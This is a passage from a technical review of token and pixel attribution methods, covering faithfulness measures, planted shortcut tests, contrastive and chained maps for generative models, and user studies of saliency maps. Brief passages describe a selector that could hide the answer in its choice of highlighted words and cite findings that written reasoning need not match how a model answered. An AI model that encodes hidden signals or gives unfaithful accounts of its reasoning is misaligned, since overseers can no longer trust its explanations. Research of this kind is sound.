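Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. It should be high, because the prediction should depend on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so despite its name, it should be low. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad at all" a 90% probability of being positive, "at all" 50%, and "not bad" 85%. Highlighting "not bad" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Both scores are good, but they don't show whether the classifier reversed the meaning of "bad" or recognised "not bad" as a phrase.

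Most methods give every word a score instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. These are their figures for film reviews, all from the same classifier:

| Scores from | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
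| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. LIME agreed with people barely more than random scores did, but it scored best on both measures of faithfulness. This trade-off isn't universal, since LIME also agreed best with people on two of the other datasets, one of them made up of sentence pairs.

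LIME also has a built-in advantage on the two measures. It scores words by deleting some of them and observing how the output changes, and both measures test how well a method predicts the effect of deleting words. Its good results could partly reflect how the model handles text with missing words, which may differ from how it handles ordinary sentences.

Input reduction gives an example of this problem. If the passage is left in place, the word "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13 for the Tesla question. The full question has a sufficiency of zero, so by this measure a meaningless fragment is better than the full question. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim their measures were the best possible, and they described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

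Later researchers tried to make the deletions gentler. In the soft versions of the two measures, each word is kept with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of the samples. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods that give high scores overall. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives the same words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps one, so the first will probably look better on sufficiency.

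Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average survival probability equals a fixed target π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

After this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency, though their own method did well on comprehensiveness. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but each sample still blanks out some words completely, so the model receives corrupted text.

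### Planting a shortcut in text

Planting a cue is a way to test a method without deleting anything. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show why such a test is needed by applying four methods to the same film-review sentence and BERT classifier. Gradient size ranked the word "eastwood" highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate actors' names with good or bad reviews couldn't tell from these rankings whether the sentence supported the suspicion.

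Part of the conflict may come from how the methods treat signs. If "eastwood" counted strongly against the predicted class, a signed method would rank it at the bottom and a method that measures only size could rank it at the top, and both would be right. Signs can't explain the whole conflict, because Integrated Gradients is also signed and ranked the word in the middle.

Bastings and colleagues invented new tokens, such as #0 and #1, and inserted them into copies of real texts to create three kinds of shortcut:

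- **Single token:** #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label is 0 if #0 comes before #1, and 1 if #1 comes first.

They added these texts to ordinary training data, making each dataset 20% larger. For the last two kinds, they also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model couldn't rely on a single token. They trained BERT and a recurrent network this way on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

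To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on new texts whose labels depended only on the special tokens. Every one of these models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The shortcut-trained models' accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell.

This is strong evidence that the models used the special tokens, though for ordered pairs it doesn't quite establish which ones. A model that used only the special token that came first would also get every test item right, and a correct map for it would highlight one token instead of two. This strategy is less likely because it would fail on many of the ordinary texts that contain a single special token.

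Bastings and colleagues then measured how many of the shortcut's tokens each map ranked at the top, and how far down the ranking they had to go to find them all. If a map ranks #0 first and #1 fifth, it gets 50% on the first measure and 5 on the second. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The best method varied with the model and the kind of shortcut. Results also depended on small choices, such as how to combine the numbers in an embedding vector or which baseline to use.

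A developer should therefore test several methods on the same kind of model, with the kind of shortcut that seems likely, before trusting one of them. Such shortcuts occur naturally. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier studies in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A map that highlighted those words would help a lot, because anyone can recognize a rating and see why the classifier might use it.

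A shortcut that depends on the order of two tokens is much harder to read from a map. A perfect map highlights #0 and #1 in both classes, so the reader can't tell whether the order matters. Bastings and colleagues limited their study to shortcuts made of particular words partly for this reason. They doubt that a person looking at a dozen highlights would notice even a simple rule about grammar and position.

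### What readers add to the highlights

Even when the scores are correct, people may misread them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to rate how important particular words had been to the model. The workers saw English and German sentences in which colours already showed each word's importance, but their ratings still depended on factors unrelated to the model, such as word length.

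This is a misreading of the score itself, separate from the question of how the classifier used the word. Schuff and colleagues estimated how much people over- or underrate different words and adjusted the colours to compensate. They also tried replacing the colours with bar charts. Both changes reduced some of the distortions.

Readers who see highlighted words supply their own reasons for the model's decision, and better colours won't fix that. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the process that led to a model's decision from the behaviour that people attribute to the model when they see a highlight. They argue that a highlight can be faithful to the process and still mislead people if the behaviour they attribute to the model doesn't match that process.

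Their argument applies even to models that seem to guarantee faithful highlights. In these models, one part selects some words and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone, which is why DeYoung and colleagues regard such highlights as inherently faithful. But the first part receives the whole text, so it could classify the text itself and encode the answer in its selection, for instance by selecting a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The highlighted comma would then be the second part's only input, but it wouldn't explain why the review was classified as positive.

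A reader would notice that the comma was odd. But if the first part sent its code in sensible words, choosing "brilliant" for every positive review that contained it, the reader would assume that the model had weighed the reviewer's praise. Similarly, someone who sees "not" and "bad" highlighted in "not bad at all" will probably assume that the classifier understood the negation, as an English speaker would, and expect it to get "not terrible" right as well.

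## What do token attributions show about large generative models?

A text classifier gives one answer about a text, so one map can explain it. A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, so each token it generates has its own map. To generate a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and selects one token.

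Each new token then becomes part of the input for the next. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 200, the map for the first output token covers the prompt, while the map for the last also covers the 199 output tokens before it. The 200 maps contain almost 220,000 scores in total, which is too many to read, so researchers usually add up the maps for a sentence or a whole answer.

### Why this word and not another?

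Given "The grandfathers of Diana", a model might continue with "drink". One could ask why it produced a verb, why it chose a verb about drinking, or why it produced "drink" and not "drinks". An attribution map for the "drink" logit combines the answers to all three questions.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separated them by mapping the difference between two logits:

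logit of "drink" − logit of "drinks"

Suppose "grandfathers" adds 3 to the logit of "drink" and 1 to that of "drinks", while "Diana" adds 2 to "drink" and 3 to "drinks". An ordinary map for "drink" scores the two words 3 and 2, so both seem to support the plural verb. A contrastive map subtracts the contributions to "drinks" and scores them 2 and −1, which shows that "Diana" favoured the singular. The subtraction also removes any amount that a word adds equally to both logits, since this doesn't affect the choice between the verbs.

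One of their tests used pronouns such as "himself" and "herself", whose gender depends on an earlier word. They counted how many other words each map ranked above that word. For GPT-2, an early language model, contrast reduced the average from 1.38 to 0.47 for gradient size and from 0.56 to 0.09 for a method that erases words. Random scores averaged 0.71, so gradient size without contrast did worse than chance. With GPT-Neo, however, contrast made the erasure method slightly worse, raising its average from 0.08 to 0.16.

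These tests assume that the model relies on the word that determines the correct answer grammatically. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the source of the sentence about Diana, left out two groups of test sentences because many had a word like "most" before the subject. In "Most grandfathers drink", the model could get the plural from "most", and an accurate map would then score lower. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier benchmark misidentified subjects, and offers a new one with 29,000 examples. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that results from small models don't necessarily carry over to larger ones.

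Readers can infer some of the feature content from the choice of alternative. If "grandfathers" really does raise the probability of "drink" relative to "drinks", the model has used something about the word that bears on number. The map still doesn't show whether the model detected a plural noun or only responded to the final "s". Changing the subject to "children", which is plural without an "s", would help distinguish these possibilities.

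### Getting through the attention layers

A contrast specifies which output to explain, but a method must still trace that output back to the input. Large language models pass their input through many attention layers, each of which computes a weighted sum of vectors for every position. The vector vᵢ carries content from token i, and the attention weight λᵢ sets how much that vector contributes to the sum. The weights also depend on the tokens, so each term λᵢvᵢ is a product of two quantities that depend on the input, which complicates relevance propagation.

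If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a content value of 4, the product adds 2 to the logit. One version of relevance propagation treats the weight as a constant and assigns both units to the content. Another assigns one unit to the content and one to whatever determined the weight. Both versions preserve the total, but in a question that begins "What year", the word "year" may matter mainly because it directs attention to a date in the passage, and the first version assigns no relevance to that effect.

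Huang and Chan adapted the idea behind Grad-CAM instead. Their method, Grad-ELLM, computes how strongly the next token's logit responds to each channel c, one of the numbers in the attention output. Calling that derivative w, the score of token i in one layer is

ReLU(sum over channels of w_c × λᵢ × vᵢ_c)

They use less sharply peaked attention weights and then combine the layers. As with Grad-CAM, the final score doesn't show what the separate channels detected.

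### Removing or replacing parts of the prompt

Context ablation removes a sentence from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer, so it needs no rule for attention layers. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple surrogate model to such measurements, much as LIME does. A drop in the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2 clearly shows that the sentence mattered, but a sentence may matter even when removing it causes no drop, because another passage might contain the same fact.

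Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace tokens instead of removing them. Their score for a prompt token is

log [P(answer | full prompt) ÷ P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)]

They compute the second probability by trying each token in the vocabulary at that position and averaging the results, weighting each replacement by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt.

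Suppose a passage says that a space probe left Earth in 1997, and the rest of the prompt makes "1997" 20% likely and "1998" 80% likely. The model answers "1997" with probability 0.9 if the passage says 1997 and 0.05 if it says 1998. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, so the score is log(0.9/0.22), or about 1.4.

The original token is always one of the terms in this average, which puts a ceiling on its score:

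score ≤ −log(probability of the token given the rest of the prompt)

If the passage gave the date twice, each "1997" might be 98% likely given the rest of the prompt, and then neither could score above 0.02. The method measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

Shilpika and colleagues tried seven prompts on eight models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They replaced each token with its most likely alternatives and generated new answers. The models gave their original answer less often when the replaced token had a high score. This is encouraging because the edited prompts were mostly plausible text, but the score already averages over the same replacements, so some agreement was inevitable. In most cases the method also matched or beat five others on tests such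 as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

In one case, the scores helped improve an answer. Researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. The reply was garbled but included the right year. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's top-ranked replacement for it was the ending of "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the reply began "The answer is 1997." The nonsense label "Passentence" worked just as well.

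The score pointed to a good place to edit, but it didn't predict the improvement. A negative score means that replacements make the original reply more likely on average, and here that reply was garbled. Shilpika and colleagues don't claim to describe the model's decision process. The method also takes a lot of computation because it runs through the whole vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

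### Following influence through written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. A map that counts only the prompt's direct effect on the answer may miss a fact in the prompt that affects the answer through one of those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method that chains together the maps for individual steps to account for these indirect effects.

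They first score how much each generated token or sentence depends on everything before it, using any existing attribution method. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one step and then an answer:

| | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
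| Influence on the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Counting only direct influence, sentence 2 is three times as important to the answer as sentence 1. CAGE adds the influence that passed through the step. Sentence 1 gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and sentence 2 gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so the order reverses. For longer chains, if A is the table of all the influences and I is the identity matrix, the total is

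A(I − A)⁻¹

Walker and Ewetz tested this on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, questions that require several steps, and requests to list some of the facts in a prompt. One measure was coverage, the share of the relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the total score. The other main test was a deletion curve over the prompt's sentences, where a smaller area is better. These are some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems:

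| Underlying method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion area, direct | Deletion area, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Sentence ablation | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. But coverage is a poor test, because an uninformative map can have perfect coverage. If a problem has three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones, a map that scores all five equally gives each relevant sentence 20% of the total, which is within the accepted range of 16.7% to 50%. Chaining tends to even out scores, and some of the improvement could come from that alone.

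The deletion results are stronger, because a map with equal scores provides no useful order for deletion. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in Walker and Ewetz's main results, though sometimes only narrowly (0.184 against 0.185 in one case).

Because of the rescaling, CAGE cannot show whether an answer came from the prompt at all. Raw influences of 0.02 and 0.01 become 67% and 33%, just as 2 and 1 would. If the model answered from what it had learned in training, CAGE would still distribute 100% of the influence over the prompt. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. But the chain needs both rules, because Walker and Ewetz found that the maps became much less faithful when they relaxed either one.

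Readers can easily infer more from an attribution map than it shows, as in one of Walker and Ewetz's examples. A model listed three facts from a prompt, and CAGE gave the source of the first fact some influence over the second and third. Walker and Ewetz take this as the model keeping track of what it has already used, to avoid repeating it. That is plausible, but the first fact might also have influenced the later ones by setting a format for the list, which would produce the same graph.

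A chain also includes only the steps that the model wrote down, so the graph omits any calculation that doesn't appear in the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a model's written reasoning didn't match how it reached its answer.

### Do the scores predict the effect of an edit?

Most of these results rely on tests that damage the prompt, and Huang and Chan found that such tests can be misleading for generative models. Before they controlled how many words each method kept, random scores looked more faithful than Integrated Gradients on film reviews, with a sufficiency of 0.132 against 0.089 (here higher is better). But the random scores had kept 80 words on average, compared with only 18 for Integrated Gradients.

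They then compared nine sets of scores at equal levels of retention, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two open-ended writing datasets. Random scores now ranked last on average sufficiency for both models, but they still did surprisingly well on comprehensiveness. They averaged 0.779 for one model, ahead of attention weights at 0.768, and tied with Integrated Gradients at 0.499 for the other.

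Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, 0.919 for the first and 0.520 for the second. The first average depends heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. On the other four datasets it averaged 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for attention weights. On the second model, Grad-ELLM led by only 0.003.

The attribution methods beat random scores only when the target level was above about one half, which for sufficiency means keeping more than half of the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result casts doubt on the usual display, which highlights only a few words.

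Madsen and colleagues make a more general argument. Since a gradient is reliable only for very small changes, it can predict the effect of removing or replacing a word only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, and ordinary training gives it no reason to be. They therefore require that

|actual change in the logit − change predicted by the scores| ≤ ξ

where ξ is an error the user can tolerate. If a gradient method predicts that removing a word will lower a logit by 0.1 and it falls by 3, the score has failed as a guide to that edit, even though the gradient is correct.

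Masking the word measures a real change, but it brings back the problem of damaged inputs, because an ordinary language model was not trained on inputs with a zero vector in place of a word. Madsen and colleagues address this by training the model on masked text from the start, as they did with their own model, Steerling-8B.

They work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling. This part of their case, which rests on earlier studies, shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee useful scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are always wrong. The remedy is sensible because a familiar mask makes the result of a deletion easier to interpret. However, a mask still removes a word's meaning, grammar and spelling together. Averaging over real words, as Shilpika and colleagues do, also avoids the strange input and doesn't require retraining the model.

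### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes both a picture and text as input, so each word it writes can have a map over the picture. If it writes "black beak", the maps for "black" and "beak" may mark the same patches, although one word is about colour and the other about a body part. A map of "black" against "yellow" could help here too, because it focuses on colour in a way that a map of "black" alone does not. The text can still be wrong when the map is in the right place, as the X-ray model's chest results showed.

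Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used maps to study whether learning to write captions changes the representations in an image encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture. They trained one copy of an encoder to name 200 bird species. They connected another copy to GPT-2 and trained it to describe the birds. Then they removed GPT-2 and trained both copies to name the species, so the final comparison was between two image classifiers.

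They made maps from the attention weights, with and without gradients, and compared them with outlines of the birds and 15 marked body parts. These are the averages for the version with gradients:

| Measure | Trained on labels | Trained on captions first | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 84.7% | higher |
| Share of score on the background | 68.5% | 61.4% | lower |
| Score near body parts, relative to the rest of the bird | 1.13 | 1.22 | higher |
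| Area when removing top patches first | 0.176 | 0.133 | lower |
| Area when removing bottom patches first | 0.772 | 0.705 | higher |

Kibria and Lafond conclude that captions make the encoder's representations more focused on the bird and "more semantically structured". The shift towards the bird does seem real. It appeared with both kinds of map, in three training runs, on photographs of pets, and with a larger encoder, although with that encoder it was very small in the maps computed without gradients. The shift might have occurred because the bird captions never mentioned the background, but it also occurred with the pet captions, which did describe the surroundings.

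The removal tests support the conclusion less well than they seem to. After caption training, the classifier lost confidence faster whichever patches were removed first, so it may be more sensitive to missing patches in general. A good map should produce a large gap between the two areas. The gap was 0.595 for the encoder trained on labels and 0.572 for the one trained on captions, which slightly favours the encoder trained on labels.

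Overlap also cannot justify the word "semantically." If both encoders relied on the beak, but one represented its colour and the other its shape, their maps could be identical. Conversely, an encoder's map could change because it gives the background less weight, even if it represents the same features as before. Kibria and Lafond warn that saliency methods are not causal and say they rely mainly on the measurements, but those measurements come from the same maps. Finding out whether captions taught the encoder about black beaks would require recolouring the beaks or testing whether their colour is easier to recover from the encoder's internal activity.

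### Finding the source and explaining its use

When people ask a model about a long document, they often mainly want to know where the answer came from. Someone asking about a contract, for example, may only need an attribution map to locate the relevant clause. Because the clause is written in ordinary language, they can interpret it themselves. Attributing the answer to whole sentences works better for this purpose than attributing it to individual tokens.

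*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works even when a company provides only the model's text output. The researchers collect prompts and answers from the model and train a second network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. This network then helps to train a third, which takes a sentence from an answer and selects the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced it. Once trained, the third network doesn't need access to the original model.

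They describe the result as observational, not causal. The method may select a clause because it fits the answer, even if the model would have written the same answer without it. The clause still helps a reader verify the answer, since it supports the answer either way. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model used the contract needs an experiment, such as changing a date in the clause and checking whether the answer changes.

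An attribution map can locate the passage a model used without explaining how the model used it. Suppose a leaflet says "do not take more than 20 mg" and the model tells a patient to take 20 mg. A perfect map from the answer to the leaflet would highlight the whole warning. The patient could then read the warning and spot the mistake, but the map wouldn't show whether the model overlooked "not", treated the maximum as the usual dose, or copied the only number it found. Huang and Chan give a similar example from a film review, in which Grad-ELLM highlighted "very little positive" while other methods tended to mark isolated words such as "positive". The longer highlight is more useful to a reader, who already knows that "very little" reverses the meaning, but it doesn't show whether the model combined the words in that way. One could begin to test this by changing "little" to "much".

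## Do the maps help people predict or check a model?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues asked fifty people to judge from attribution maps whether a network relied more on a photograph or on the caption written across the bottom. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying the amount of noise in the captions for each network. Without noise, every photograph of a cab carried the word "cab". With 30% noise, there was a 30% chance that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If it still classified them well, they inferred that it relied more on the picture than on the caption.

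Each crowd worker saw maps from only one network, trained with either no noise or 100% noise in the captions. For each kind of object and each of two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps. They then rated how important the picture and the caption each were on ten-point scales, and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

Workers were very confident about a similar share of their right and wrong answers. The maps from the two methods never both led workers to the right answer in the same case.

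The right answers are only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that does well without captions might still rely on them when they are there. This is quite possible after training with perfect captions, so workers may have been partly right when they judged from that network's maps of cabs that the caption mattered more. This uncertainty is less likely to explain the result with 100% noise. Those captions gave the network nothing useful to learn, yet workers saw no clear difference between picture and caption in its maps of cabs.

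The experiment doesn't show whether the maps' scores were in the wrong place or the workers misread accurate maps. It is also almost nine years old and covers only two methods and three kinds of object.

### Benefits, costs and no effect

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. It includes only studies that measured how well people did at a task, because people often like explanations that don't help them.

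In 47 of the studies, researchers compared people who had maps with people who had none. Maps improved performance in 55% of them, worsened it in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because, within a single study, maps can help under one condition and make no difference under another. These percentages don't measure how large the effects were.

Maps helped mostly with tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding out whether it has a bias, and less with tasks about the image, such as naming a bird or diagnosing a disease with the AI's help. This makes sense, because a map contains information about the model. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the background can check whether the map highlights it. The map is less useful to someone who can't tell two warblers apart and needs to know what the difference looks like.

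Maps helped most consistently when people used them to look for bugs and biases. In interviews, professional developers said that maps helped them form and test hypotheses about what a model was using. But some developers stopped searching once a few examples showed an apparent fault, and the quality testers who judged dog classifiers often failed to reject a faulty model outright.

### Predicting a model's answers

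Simulatability, a person's ability to predict what a model will do on new inputs, is a stricter test of whether people understand the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two versions. In forward simulation, the person studies some explained examples and then predicts the model's answers to new ones. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of that input. For example, after seeing a photograph of a wolf in the snow, the person might predict the model's answer if grass replaced the snow.

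People can score well on a test of predicting a model's answers without understanding the model. Suppose a method drew a red square whenever the model answered "wolf" and a blue one whenever it answered "husky". People who could see the squares during the test would predict every answer correctly. If the model is usually right, people can also do well by naming the animal themselves. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained examples separate from the test items in forward simulation, and made sure that the model was wrong on half of the inputs.

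Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran forward simulation on a large scale, with 1,150 crowd workers and three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network had learned to use the background, snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the network told apart two plant families that people can't distinguish by the shape of the leaf.
- **Foxes:** the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the pictures were ones it had got wrong.

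Each participant did one task with one kind of map, except for one group that had no maps. Another group had control maps, which a program computed from the pictures without using the network. Participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and any maps, then predicted the network's answers to seven new pictures without maps. They did this three times.

Colin and colleagues define the usefulness of a method as

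utility = accuracy of people who had maps ÷ accuracy of people who had none

A score above 1 means that the maps helped. These are the scores over all three rounds:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
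| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky-or-wolf network's output about 82% of the time, compared with 62% without maps. That is a large gain from only fifteen pictures, and among the best evidence that attribution maps can help people understand a model. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also produced statistically significant gains. On the leaf images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but still significant gains, and no method helped on the fox images.

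Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control maps lowered people's accuracy, but the table supports this only weakly. The control group scored only slightly lower than the group without maps on huskies and wolves, and slightly higher on leaves. Each group had about thirty people, so these small differences may be due to chance.

### Why the fox maps didn't help

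Colin and colleagues used deletion scores to check whether unfaithfulness could explain why the maps didn't help on the fox task. The scores were no worse for the foxes than for the other tasks. On the tasks where maps did help, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

Another possibility is that the fox maps were too complicated to read. However, a map's size after image compression, a rough measure of its complexity, was only weakly linked to its usefulness.

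They favour the explanation that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people can't tell from it whether the network responds to pointed or rounded ears, or to a narrow or broad base. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method.

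This fits the distinction between localisation and feature content very well, but three tasks are a small sample for a correlation. The tasks also differed in other ways. The husky-or-wolf network followed a simple rule about the background, whereas the fox network's mistakes may not follow any rule a person could learn from fifteen pictures, even if an explanation named every feature the network used.

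### Cats, horses and film reviews

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller study, which asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study twelve similar training pictures, including some that the network had got wrong. Half also saw relevance propagation maps of these examples.

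Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was barely significant, and 60.7% is low. The network reported the animal in ten of the fourteen pictures, including four that didn't contain it, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. (Participants didn't know this.)

Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. Those figures would fit the average of 60.7% if they describe only the people who saw maps. In that case, almost all of the benefit came from better predictions of mistakes.

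The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to name features that mattered to the network, and separated those a map could highlight, such as legs or a tail, from general properties, such as colour or contrast. Features a map could highlight made up 84% of the answers from people with maps and 55% from people without. The maps may have taught people something true, but a map that draws attention to the legs may also lead them to overlook the brightness or blur of the whole picture, which a network can respond to as well. Maps for animals the network missed were hardly any use, because they highlighted very little and couldn't mark what was absent.

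Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on a table of personal records that a network used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Only one of the five, LIME, is a standard attribution method. It improved people's predictions of the model's output by 11 percentage points on the table but by only 1 point on the reviews.

A likely reason is that table columns have names, so a reader who sees a high LIME score for the age column knows that the network used age, whereas a high score for a word leaves open how the network used it. But the evidence for this is thin. There were only 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, and the margin of error on the 11 points was almost 9. Everyone also made their predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for some of any gain.

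One of the reviews shows how a word map can fail in counterfactual simulation. The original review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the network rated it positive. The altered version replaced these words with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the network rated it negative. LIME had listed five words from the original, including the three that changed, but each had a weight smaller than 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. Someone who added up these weights would expect the loss of three words to lower the score by less than 0.12 and the rating to stay positive. No map of the original review could have shown how the network would respond to "devoid", which appeared only in the altered version.

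Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the network's answer. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they had rated highly. LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods on the film reviews, although it hardly improved people's predictions.

### Deciding whether to believe the answer

In many proposed uses of attribution maps, a person judges an image, with the model's prediction and a map as advice. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this on everyday objects and dog breeds, using both ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the network. Maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. On the dog breeds, people who worked with the AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone.

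The maps may not be responsible for all of that, since people can overrule a correct answer with or without a map, and a comparison with the AI alone doesn't show how much the maps contributed. But Müller reports that in the same study, maps lowered people's performance on the altered dog photographs. She suggests that people who didn't know the breeds took the map as a reason to accept the network's answer even when it was wrong.

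*HIVE* (2021) found the same tendency in a study of nearly 1,000 people, which tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in visual explanations. The explanations made people trust the predictions, including wrong ones, and didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell them apart. In one task, participants saw a picture with four candidate answers and a map for each. Labels such as "class 1" replaced the class names, so people had only the maps to go by. They beat random guessing in some conditions but not in others.

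*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that *HIVE* gets unreliable answers because it has people rate vague qualities on fine scales. This objection matters most for the two built-in methods that explain an answer by its similarity to stored examples. It is weaker for a task in which people choose one of four answers.

Part of the trouble may be that people take a map that covers the object as a sign that the answer is right. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, describe a network that answers "grass" for a picture of a beagle while its map covers the dog. A viewer would probably think the network had answered "beagle". In their experiment, people's judgement of whether a map fitted an object also depended on whether it was drawn as a heatmap, contour lines or a plain mask. People were more willing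 to accept a map that spilled over the object's edges than one that covered too little of the object. A designer can therefore make the same scores look more or less reassuring.

Maps can also mislead doctors. In a study by Sayres and colleagues that Müller discusses, maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present, but also led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. A map always highlights something, so a doctor may start to find a problem in the bright area.

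Maps generally helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right, but they tended to help with tasks about the AI when it was wrong, because people have different goals in the two kinds of task. If a map highlights the snow instead of the wolf, someone checking the model learns something from it, while someone trying to identify the animal is only misled.

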